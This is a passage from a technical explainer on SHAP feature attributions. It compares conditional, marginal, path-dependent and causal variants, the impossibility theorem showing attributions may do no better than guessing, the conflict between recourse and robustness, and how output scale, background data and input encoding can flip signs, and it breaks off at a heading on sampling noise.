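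Conditional SHAP is linear when the list of inputs and their distribution are fixed, meaning that attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. Sundararajan and Najmi also criticize it for violating linearity, but their example changes the list of inputs. In that example, an input $y$ gets 22.5 for the model $y^2$ and nothing for the model $x$, but 13.25 for $y^2+x$. They treat the first two models as functions of one input each. If all three are treated as functions of both inputs, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25.

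Estimation raises a more practical objection. If no other example in the data shares any value with the one being explained, which is common with continuous inputs, then any single input value identifies the example. Whichever input comes first in an order therefore gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every input then gets the same attribution. The signs are also all the same, and depend only on whether the prediction is above or below average. Grouping similar examples avoids this, but they found that the attributions then depended on how similar the examples had to be.

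### Unrealistic combinations of inputs

Marginal SHAP has a different weakness. It mixes values from different examples, so it often runs the model on combinations that never occur. The training data doesn't show what the model should output for these combinations, but the outputs still affect the SHAP value and can determine its sign.

Suppose half the flats in a data set have one bedroom and an area of about 30 square metres, and the other half have four bedrooms and an area of about 90. A model predicts a rent of $40\cdot\text{area}-0.5\cdot\text{area}^2$ for one-bedroom flats and $800+10\cdot\text{area}$ for four-bedroom ones. For flats like those in the data, the predicted rent rises with area in both groups.

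| | 30 square metres | 90 square metres |
|---|---|---|
| One bedroom | 750 | −450 |
| Four bedrooms | 1,100 | 1,700 |

The data contain no one-bedroom flats of 90 square metres, and the model's prediction for such a flat is absurd. This prediction determines the sign of the SHAP value for area in a large flat. With a small flat as the baseline, area contributes −1,200 if it is added first and +600 if it is added second, for an average of −300. With another large flat as the baseline, area contributes nothing. Averaging over the two baselines gives a marginal SHAP value of −150. If the model had predicted 1,350 for the non-existent flat, with its predictions for real flats unchanged, the value would have been +300.

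The SHAP curve has the same problem. One more square metre raises the predicted rent of the large flat by 10 but lowers its marginal SHAP value for area by about 5. Conditional SHAP gives the right slope of +10, because an area near 90 implies four bedrooms. The wrong sign from marginal SHAP does not contradict the guarantee, since the model is not monotone for one-bedroom flats. A monotonicity constraint during training would prevent the error.

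Some data sets make unrealistic combinations almost unavoidable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* gives the example of a model whose third input is the product of the first two. Replacing any one of them alone nearly always produces an impossible example. The paper also describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial examples KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair.

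*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) argues that explanations can be badly wrong if they ignore dependence between inputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland developed several ways to estimate the absent inputs from the known ones and released them in the R package shapr. One assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. Another gives more weight to training examples that resemble the one being explained, and a third combines these two.

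One example applies KernelSHAP and the combined method to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 measures of customers' bank transactions, sorted into 12 groups of correlated inputs. For one customer, the twelfth group lowered the predicted risk more than any other group according to KernelSHAP, but raised it the most according to the combined method. The correct answer depends on which definition of SHAP one accepts.

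The simulations on both sides show how well software estimates each group's preferred quantity, but they cannot show which quantity is better. Aas and colleagues measured errors against exact conditional SHAP values and found their methods more accurate than KernelSHAP when inputs were correlated. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, measured errors against $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the marginal SHAP value, and found marginal SHAP more accurate.

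### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because it assigns credit only to inputs the model uses, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it accounts for the correlations among inputs.

Janzing and colleagues' example with two equal binary inputs shows the difference. The formulas $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_2-x_1$ give identical predictions for every case that occurs in the data. When both inputs are 1, the attributions for $x_1$ are:

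| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | +0.25 |
| $2x_2-x_1$ | −0.5 | +0.25 |

Marginal SHAP describes each formula correctly. But all three formulas fit the data equally well, so which one training finds may be an accident. Conditional SHAP gives the same values for all three because it depends only on predictions for realistic cases. Enouen and Liu prefer it for this reason, and say that marginal methods put too much weight on a model's algebra and too little on its statistical structure.

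Chen, Janizek and colleagues support their compromise with two tests. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then followed each ranking to set up to ten inputs to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that this replacement causes. Still, the test shows how much less an applicant can lower the predicted risk by following the conditional ranking, which can give high ranks to inputs that have little or no effect on the lender's decision.

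The second test used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When the model kept only a few genes from each correlated group, conditional SHAP ranked more of the true genes near the top than marginal SHAP did. A model that spread its weights over correlated genes did about as well with marginal SHAP. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The rankings used average absolute SHAP values, so the test did not assess their signs.

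Marginal SHAP is better than conditional SHAP for determining whether raising an input raises the model's output. Conditional SHAP combines the input's own effect with the information its value carries about other inputs, and that information can outweigh the input's own effect, as in the lender's example. Using marginal SHAP still requires checking that the model behaves sensibly on the input combinations the method creates.

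### What common software computes

Since version 0.47, SHAP's default for tree models has depended on whether the user supplies background data. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples. For linear models, SHAP offers both marginal and conditional values, depending on the "masker", the setting that controls how the software fills in absent inputs. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, uses the path-dependent mode by default.

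| Software and setting | Version of SHAP |
|---|---|
| SHAP, TreeExplainer with background data | Marginal |
| SHAP, TreeExplainer without background data | Path-dependent |
| SHAP, KernelExplainer | Marginal |
| SHAP, LinearExplainer with the Independent or Partition masker | Marginal |
| SHAP, LinearExplainer with the Impute masker | Conditional |
| shapiq, TreeExplainer by default | Path-dependent |
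| shapr | Conditional |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different signs for two trees that compute the same function. An example is the lender's formula, $f=-0.2x_1+x_2$, when each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are equal in 90% of cases. A tree can represent this formula by splitting on either input first.

If the tree splits on $x_1$ first and only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm follows the branch for that value and weights the next split by the shares of training examples in that branch. In the branch for $x_1=1$, 90% of the examples also have $x_2=1$, which gives an output of 0.7. For $x_1=0$, the output is 0.1. If the tree splits on $x_2$ first and $x_2$ is absent, the algorithm follows both branches with equal weight, so the correlation has no effect.

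| First split | Output with only $x_1$ known, for $x_1=0$ and $x_1=1$ | Change in the SHAP value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.1 and 0.7 | +0.2 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.3 | −0.2 |

Raising $x_1$ lowers the model's output by 0.2 in both cases. The first tree reproduces the error of conditional SHAP, while the second gives the marginal result. Boosted models contain hundreds of trees that split in different orders, so their path-dependent values are a hard-to-interpret mixture. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the method implicitly assumes the inputs follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

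Path-dependent values are also a poor substitute for conditional ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* notes that they cannot credit an input that no tree splits on, because the trees contain no information about it. In one of Aas and colleagues' simulations, with ten correlated and skewed inputs, TreeSHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.181 relative to the exact conditional values. The error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP, which ignores correlation, and 0.199 for the best of their own methods.

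An analyst might therefore train a model with monotonicity constraints, pass it to TreeExplainer without background data, and get SHAP curves that slope against those constraints. The model would satisfy the constraints, but the guarantee would not apply to the values the software computed. Supplying background data and selecting the "interventional" mode avoids this.

### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

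Some variants use causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed, keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the lender's example, income affects how much people spend, so income should come first. Spending then contributes only $b_1(x_1-rx_2)$, whose slope of −0.2 matches the model's.

The result depends on the assumed causal order. If spending affected income instead, the slope would be $b_1+rb_2$, or +0.6. Van de Wiel and colleagues show that this slope equals the total effect in a standard mediation analysis, which is the direct effect of $x_1$ plus its indirect effect through $x_2$. The ordinary conditional slope of +0.2 is the average of −0.2 and +0.6, as if the analyst gave equal weight to two incompatible causal orders.

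One study used asymmetric values to predict relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Genes can influence tumour stage, so the researchers placed genes before stage in the ordering. This moved credit from stage to genes, especially for patients in the two most advanced stages. Asymmetric values can also handle redundant inputs. If one input is a copy of another, placing the original first gives the copy an attribution of zero and leaves the other attributions as they were without the copy. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* describes the method's sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

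Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues, keep all the orders and change the value function. They use the model's average output after an intervention that sets the known inputs to their values in the real world. Janzing and colleagues' argument concerns interventions on the numbers inside the program, where no input affects another. In the real world, setting a cause also changes its effects, but setting an effect leaves its causes alone. For the lender's model, the two variants give these slopes for spending:

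| Reason for the correlation | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Income affects spending | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Spending affects income | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Something else affects both | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Causal Shapley values require more information than asymmetric ones, as the third row shows. Asymmetric values handle a correlation from a shared cause the same way as any other correlation without a known order. To compute causal values, the analyst must know whether the inputs share a hidden cause or influence each other. Van de Wiel and colleagues say that analysts often lack this knowledge in clinical prediction, which is one reason they chose asymmetric values. They warn against interpreting those values causally without further assumptions. Both variants describe only the model's prediction, so if the model is wrong, they can give the wrong direction for a patient's actual survival even when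 the causal assumptions are right.

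## The theorem that attributions need not beat guessing

Choosing a different version of SHAP does not remove every error about direction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024) proves that a reader who uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients to infer how a model behaves near an example may do no better than tossing a coin. The theorem applies to many attribution methods and many kinds of model, but it describes the worst case among those models.

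The theorem covers two kinds of question. The first is whether the output rises or falls as one input changes near the example. This matters for recourse, which is advice on which inputs a person should change to get a better result. The second is whether the output responds to the input at all, for instance whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

### The premises

The theorem needs two properties of the attribution method. One is completeness, so the attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average background prediction. The other is linearity, which here concerns only additive models, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$. Each input must get the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Together, the two properties leave no freedom for such models:

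$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(X_i)\bigr].$$

Marginal SHAP satisfies this formula, and so does Integrated Gradients if it averages over the same background data. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a closely related result for a single baseline. If a model uses only one input, completeness and a rule that unused inputs get zero are enough to determine every attribution.

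Gradients and LIME are not complete in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to them. It does not cover conditional SHAP with correlated inputs either, because conditional SHAP can attribute one input's term to another. But conditional and marginal SHAP are identical for a model with a single input, so switching between them does not avoid the basic problem.

The third premise is that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of the example. The neighbourhood is the range the question covers, such as incomes within 5,000 dollars of an applicant's own. In practice some of the data nearly always lie outside it, because analysts usually draw background data from the whole population.

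Finally, the set of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined at bends. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. With enough of these units, a network can represent any piecewise linear function of one input with finitely many bends.

### What counts as guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a credit score falls with income near the applicant, and the alternative is that it rises. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and gives a probability of concluding that the score rises. The rule can use more than the sign of income's attribution.

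The test's sensitivity is its probability of answering "rises" when the score does rise. Its specificity is its probability of answering "falls" when the score does fall. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model in the class on which the test does worst. A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A biased coin that says "rises" 70% of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that for every test based on such attributions,

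$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The test's sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1, which the biased coin already achieves. Making the test more sensitive lowers the maximum specificity it can have.

### A proof with one input

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, in thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 40, the neighbourhood around that income runs from 35 to 45, and the background data contain two people, who earn 20 and 60. The table shows the scores from five possible models. Each model's score changes linearly between the incomes listed. The SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score of the two background people.

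| Model | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 | Near the applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 | Rises | +10 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | Falls | +10 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | Rises | −10 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | Flat | +10 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | Rises | 0 |

Models A and B respond to income in opposite ways near the applicant but have the same SHAP value for it. Models A and C are identical throughout the neighbourhood, yet their SHAP values for income have opposite signs. Knowing the prediction as well doesn't help us tell the models apart, because all five give the applicant a score of 50.

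Suppose a test outputs "rises" with probability $q$ when the SHAP value is +10. It is correct for model A with probability $q$, so its sensitivity is at most $q$. It is correct for model B with probability $1-q$, so its specificity is at most $1-q$. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore sum to at most 1.

The same argument works for any SHAP value and any local slope. If a share $p$ of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood, raising the model's output for those people by $h$ lowers the applicant's SHAP value by $ph$ without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant. When half of the background data lie outside, a rise of 20 lowers the SHAP value by 10. When only 1% do, the same change requires a rise of 1,000, and so a much more extreme model.

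Extra inputs don't help the reader, because each can have its own additive term, and adjusting that term far from the example can give that input any attribution. Every input can then have the same attribution in model A as in model B.

A test based on SHAP values cannot always tell whether the output responds to the input at all. It cannot distinguish Model A from Model D, although the output of one rises by 20 points across the neighbourhood and the output of the other is flat. Model E's output also rises by 20 points, but its SHAP value is zero, so a value of zero does not show that the model ignores the input.

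### Random polynomials

The models in the table bend sharply, but attributions and slopes can also disagree in a family of smooth models,

$$f(x)=ax^n-x,$$

where $a$ is random. Take a single baseline of 0, an example at $x=1$, and a value of $a$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The attribution is $a-1$ and the slope is $na-1$, so the signs disagree when $a$ lies between $1/n$ and 1. The probability of this is

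$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1n\right),$$

which is 25% for $n=2$, 40% for $n=5$, and close to 50% for large $n$. Every disagreement is of the same kind: the model dips below its value at the baseline and has begun to recover by $x=1$, but has not yet recovered fully. The slope is then positive while the attribution is still negative.

These percentages depend heavily on how one draws the models. If $a$ ranges from 0 to 10, the signs disagree only 5% of the time for $n=2$, and less than 10% for every $n$. The background data matter too. With $a$ between 0 and 2 and $n=2$, replacing the single baseline with two background examples at −1 and +1 keeps the mean at zero but makes the attribution −1 for every $a$. The slope is positive for 75% of the values of $a$, so the signs now disagree 75% of the time. Disagreement therefore doesn't require sharp bends, but none of these percentages estimates the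 error rate for trained models.

### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients values for various inputs, and compared these values with how the network's output behaved. On data about wine quality, they checked whether the output rose or fell as an input increased. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they checked whether the output responded to an input at all.

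As the theorem predicts, the results lay near the guessing line, where sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The tests' accuracy was also no better than guessing.

The researchers reported accuracy and also plotted sensitivity against specificity, because accuracy alone can mislead. They note in their conference poster that guessing can be right more than half the time when the data are unbalanced. If the output rises in 80% of cases, a test that always returns "rises" is right 80% of the time, but its specificity is zero.

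However, a test that reads only the raw sign of a SHAP value can fail to beat guessing even for a linear model. In such a model, the sign for income matches the sign of the slope only for people who earn more than the background mean. If half of people do, the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, the same as guessing. If only 40% do, which is possible because a few high earners can pull up the mean, both are 40%, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the sign for everyone below the mean would give the right answer every time.

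A result near the guessing line on such a test therefore does not show that a network has the kind of bends used in the proof, because the network might instead be nearly linear. Telling these explanations apart requires a test that accounts for whether each input is above or below its background mean, or one that follows the SHAP curve.

### Which assumptions avoid the theorem

Later papers have mostly narrowed the theorem's scope rather than disputed its proof. Taimeskhanov and Garreau say it describes what happens when the assumptions are too general. Stronger assumptions about the model can make an attribution informative about direction.

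If the model is linear, dividing an input's SHAP value by the input's distance from its background mean gives the slope exactly. If the model is monotone but its direction is unknown, the sign of any non-zero baseline Shapley attribution gives the direction, as long as the baseline is below the example. If developers imposed a direction, the reader knows it without SHAP.

Smoothness also helps. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that are complete and linear and give zero to unused inputs. They show that the attributions equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder's upper limit is proportional to the model's greatest curvature, if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the attributions. With one input and a baseline $b$, a Taylor expansion gives

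$$\left|\frac{\phi}{x-b}-f'(x)\right|\le\frac{M\,|x-b|}{2},$$

where $M$ is the greatest rate at which the slope changes. Suppose an applicant earns 40 and the baseline is 20, both in thousands of dollars. If the slope changes by at most 0.05 per thousand and income has an attribution of +30, the average slope between the two incomes is 1.5 points per thousand. The slope at 40 must then be between 1 and 2. Models A to E have sharp bends, where the slope changes all at once, so this limit does not apply to them.

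More attributions can also help. In model A, the SHAP value rises from 0 at an income of 35 to +20 at 45, while in model B it falls from +20 to 0 over the same range. When a model has only one input, its SHAP curve has the same slope as the model, so two points on the curve distinguish these models even though one does not.

Interactions can also give the SHAP curve the wrong slope. With two inputs, as in the drug model, the curve's slope is halfway between the example's own slope and the average slope over the background data. If the example's slope is +2 and the average is −3, the curve's slope is −0.5. So if any interaction is possible, the curve is no more reliable in the worst case than a single SHAP value. Without interactions, however, the curve always has the right slope, while a single SHAP value can still have the wrong sign.

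Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the models in a class that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models, as a set, are worse at fitting random labels, which is a standard measure of complexity.

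By this standard, one marginal SHAP explanation is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values at an example depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one input value with the example. A deep tree can fit any sample of other points with tiny branches that contain no point sharing an input value with the example. The SHAP values therefore do not restrict the tree's outputs on the sample. The result also holds for additive models whose terms are deep trees, although SHAP recovers each term's value at the example, up to a constant. For trees with a fixed maximum depth, SHAP becomes informative once the sample is large enough.

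Günther and colleagues define "informative" by what an explanation reveals about the model away from the example, so an uninformative explanation can still be right about direction there. They also prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even though the gradient gives the exact slope at the example. One of their remedies is to provide evidence about a whole region, such as a guarantee that the explanation changes slowly around the example.

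Another response is to replace the distant background data. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) uses small random changes centred on the example instead, so the model's behaviour far away has much less influence on the attributions. However, the method measures how much the variance of the output falls when an input becomes known. In a linear model with independent changes, an input with weight $w$ gets $-w^2$ times the variance of its changes. Weights of +2 and −2 therefore give the same attribution, so the method does not show the direction of an input's effect.

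*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but a different subject. It proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can satisfy three requirements at once, including faithfulness to the model and stability when developers retrain it. A ranking could be unstable even if every input's direction were clear.

Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence of imperfect methods. It criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not use methods such as SHAP until researchers have defined exactly what these methods measure. This does not address the objection from Bilodeau and colleagues, who define the question precisely and then show that an attribution may not answer it.

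### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To test whether the output responds to an input, for example, an analyst can try random values from the neighbourhood and check whether the output changes. The poster gives a guarantee for $n$ runs of the model:

$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

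Here $\delta$ is the neighbourhood's radius, $\varepsilon$ sets the size of response to detect, and $L$ is the most the output can change per unit of the input. Specificity is perfect because a flat model never triggers a false alarm. The limit $L$ prevents the response from being confined to an extremely narrow spike. The fraction in the formula is the share of the neighbourhood in which a random value would reveal the response.

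The number of runs needed grows quickly when the response depends on several inputs changing together. With one input and a share of 0.4, five runs have a $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%, chance of revealing the response. With ten inputs, each with a share of 0.4, a random combination reveals it with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500, so 20,000 runs have about an 88% chance of at least one success.

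The formula overestimates the chance of success if the response peaks at the edge of the neighbourhood, because only one side of the peak then lies inside it. Halving the share to 0.2 reduces the chance of success with five runs to 67%, and it takes 11 runs to exceed 90%. With ten inputs, a peak in a corner makes each run about a thousand times less likely to succeed. Analysts also rarely know $L$ for a trained network, and a network with steep segments can have a large $L$.

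Questions about direction are often easier. To find out whether raising an applicant's income from 40 to 45 raises the score, an analyst needs only two runs and no assumption about $L$. Checking that the score rises throughout the range from 35 to 45 takes more work. Eleven runs cover it in steps of 1, but the score could still dip between them. If it rises by $r$ over a step of length $s$, the largest possible dip below its value at the start of the step is

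$$\frac{Ls-r}{2}.$$

With $L=3$ and a rise of 2 points per step, no hidden dip can exceed 0.5 points.

SHAP usually requires many more model runs than this. KernelSHAP with 1,000 sampled subsets and 100 background examples runs the model 100,000 times to explain one prediction. Those runs produce attributions for every input, but directly testing a small increase in each of ten inputs takes only 11 runs, including one for the original prediction.

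The main obstacle is that an applicant who receives only a list of SHAP values cannot query the model, as the lender can. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose, along with the explanation, how simple or stable the model is. They doubt that, without this information, current methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns a person's right to an explanation.

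### Recourse and robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method, even with full access to the model, can always give recourse advice that changes smoothly from one person to the next. The proof also covers methods that are neither complete nor linear.

They read an attribution as a direction in which to change the inputs, so a positive number means "raise this input" and a negative one means "lower it". Suppose a person can change their inputs by a total distance of at most $\delta$ and wants to improve the result by at least $\tau$. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever such an improvement is possible, its attributions point towards a change that achieves it. The attributions have to match only the direction of that change, not its length. The method is robust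 if small changes in a person's inputs never cause a sudden jump in the attributions.

The conflict already arises for $f(x)=x^2$ when the person wants to raise the output. Take $\delta=2$ and $\tau=1$. Moving right by 2 raises the output by $4x+4$, which is at least 1 if $x\ge-0.75$. By symmetry, moving left works if $x\le0.75$. The attribution must be negative to the left of −0.75 and positive to the right of 0.75. If it changes continuously, it must pass through zero in between. A zero attribution doesn't indicate a direction, although the person could reach the goal by moving either way.

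SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, gives an attribution of $2x$ in this model and fails at $x=0$. Integrated Gradients can fail over a much wider range of $x$. Fokkema and colleagues use the model $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0. A person at $x=2$ who wants to lower the output and can change $x$ by at most 1 has to increase $x$. But the attribution is $e^{-4}-1$, about −0.98, which points toward decreasing $x$, and that would raise the output. Baseline Shapley gives the same number because the model has only one input.

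Fokkema and colleagues took a practical example from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. They built a model that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For two rejected pictures, darkening the background would have helped. On one, gradients and one of two versions of LIME gave useful results. On the other, every method failed. SHAP gave all pixels a very small negative value, which suggests darkening the whole picture equally, but that does not change the contrast.

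Some models avoid the conflict. If the model is increasing in the only input that a person can change, the advice to raise it is useful and perfectly stable. Fokkema and colleagues show that when all of a classifier's inputs can change, there is no conflict if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The advice is then to move towards the nearest accepted point. This result covers linear classifiers, but not a model that accepts everything outside a circle. For someone at the centre of the circle, all directions are equally good, and people on opposite sides of the centre need opposite advice.

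Fokkema and colleagues argue that, when the aim is recourse, useful advice should matter more than robustness. Two people with almost identical inputs may then get opposite but correct recommendations. They also suggest reporting a set of directions instead of a single attribution, which would let the options change more gradually. For someone at zero in the $x^2$ model, the explanation would list both raising and lowering the input.

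## Choices that change the sign or size for the same model

Two analysts who use marginal SHAP to explain the same prediction from the same model can report opposite signs for an input. This can happen if one explains log-odds and the other probabilities, or if they compare the example with different background data, encode an input differently or draw different random samples.

### Output scale

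Many classifiers compute log-odds $z$ and convert them to a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a model has one input, and two background examples have log-odds of −6 and 2. The example to explain has log-odds of −1.

| Scale | Background outputs | Background average | Example | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 and 2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Probability | 0.002 and 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.269 | −0.17 |

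The signs differ because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. The extreme value of −6 greatly lowers the average log-odds but hardly affects the average probability. If that background example had log-odds of −3 instead, both SHAP values would be negative.

Any change in the input that raises the log-odds also raises the probability, because the logistic function is increasing. If the example's log-odds rise from −1 to 0, its SHAP value rises from +1 to +2 on the log-odds scale and from −0.17 to +0.06 on the probability scale. A model that is monotone on one scale is monotone in the same direction on the other, so neither SHAP curve can slope in the opposite direction.

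Without monotonicity, the log-odds and probability SHAP curves can slope in opposite directions. For example, the earlier drug model could use the product of dose and benefit per unit as the log-odds of recovery. For a patient with a benefit of −1 and a dose of 2, a higher dose then lowers the chance of recovery. If the baseline patient has a benefit of 3, the SHAP curve for dose has a slope of +1 in log-odds and about −0.05 in probability, so only the probability scale gives the right direction. If the patient's benefit is −3 instead and the baseline's is 1, the slopes are −1 and about +0.05, so only the log-odds scale gives the right direction.

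Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the signs of SHAP values disagree when the same model's output is expressed as log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision ("yes" when the log-odds are at least zero). They used a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed inputs and simulated a million examples for each setting. In the table, the spread is each input's standard deviation multiplied by its coefficient.

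| Mean log-odds | Spread of the two inputs | Log-odds and probability disagree | Probability and decision disagree | Log-odds and decision disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 16.81% | 23.94% |

When the inputs vary little, the logistic function is almost a straight line over the data, so SHAP values for log-odds and probability agree. The function is almost a step when the inputs vary a lot, like the model's yes-or-no decision.

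SHAP values in log-odds and in probability can also disagree because the mean log-odds is above zero. In the last row's model, an example with both inputs at their means has SHAP values of exactly zero in log-odds. Its predicted probability is about 0.73, though, while the population average is about 0.64. Kumar and Chandran's formula assigns +0.02 of that gap to the input with the smaller spread and about +0.07 to the input with the larger spread. An example slightly below the mean in that second input can therefore have a negative SHAP value for it in log-odds and a positive one in probability.

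The scale can also change which input has the larger absolute SHAP value. With spreads of 2 and 1, switching from log-odds to probability changed this in 3.5% of examples when the mean log-odds were 0, and in 5.5% when they were 1. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people will use, such as a bank's decision to accept or reject an application. But SHAP values for a decision jump at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

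### Background data

For a linear model, the effect of changing the background data follows from the formula $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. If background sets $A$ and $B$ have means $\mu_i^A$ and $\mu_i^B$, then

$$\phi_i^B-\phi_i^A=\beta_i\,(\mu_i^A-\mu_i^B).$$

Everyone's SHAP value for the input shifts by the same amount. The sign flips for exactly those people whose input lies between the two means.

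Suppose the lender that uses the score $2\cdot\text{income}-3\cdot\text{debt}$ compares an applicant first with all applicants and then only with those it approved. The applicant has an income of 55 and a debt of 15, both in thousands of dollars, so the score is 65.

| Background | Mean income | Mean debt | Average score | SHAP value, income | SHAP value, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 20 | 40 | +10 | +15 |
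| Approved applicants | 65 | 12 | 94 | −20 | −9 |

Both signs change, and income now has a larger attribution than debt. The slopes are still +2 and −3. Both explanations are correct, because the applicant earns more and owes less than applicants in general, but earns less and owes more than approved applicants. Molnar's 2025 *Mindful Modeler* post on this dependence on the comparison group is subtitled "Or why height doesn't matter in the NBA". A height of 195 centimetres is unusual in the general population but ordinary among professional basketball players.

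Changing the background can reverse the slope of the SHAP curve in a model with interactions, such as the original drug model. If the model is monotone, no background can give the curve the wrong direction.

Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company could deliberately make a protected input look unimportant by choosing a biased background sample that still resembles the original data.

### Encoding of inputs

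An encoding turns an attribute into the numbers a model receives. Reversing a code leaves the SHAP value unchanged but reverses the direction of the input's effect. Suppose a model adds 3 points of risk for smokers, who make up 20% of the background data. For a non-smoker, the input "smoker" has a SHAP value of 3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.6. If the developer records "non-smoker" instead, the coefficient becomes −3 and the SHAP value is −3 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.6. Raising the input now lowers the risk, and the red and blue dots in a beeswarm plot swap colors.

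One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) note in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that a non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer may then appear twice, once because "smoker = no" is 1 and again because "smoker = yes" is 0. They add the columns' SHAP values to get the attribute's total. The direction of a single column's effect means little, because raising one column requires lowering another.

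Grouping values into ranges has a larger effect. Hwang and colleagues used a boosted tree model to predict whether people in US census data had an income above 50,000 dollars. For one person, age was the most important input, with a SHAP value of 0.99 in size. The researchers divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median age in their range. The value shrank to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although the model had not changed.

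They also used an automated search for the range boundaries that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. As a check, they measured the share of explanations whose values still added up to the model's original decision. This share was 88.6% with two ranges and 94.7% with six on the income data, and at least 94% throughout on data about public health insurance. Grouping White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race in the insurance data close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched the decision. A lender could use such groupings to hide from an auditor how much its model relies on age or race.

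The largest shifts in that study, up to 20 places in the ranking, came from a separate experiment that retrained the model after each change of encoding, so they may partly reflect differences between models.

These results concern size and rank, but grouping can also flip a SHAP value's sign. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 per year of age and the background mean is 43. Age then has a SHAP value of +0.1 for a person aged 44. If the analyst treats everyone aged 35 to 44 as 40, and the mean stays at 43, the value becomes −0.3. Grouping also changes how the score responds to age. Going from 36 to 44 raises the original model's score by 0.8 but has no effect in the grouped version.

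### Sampling noise

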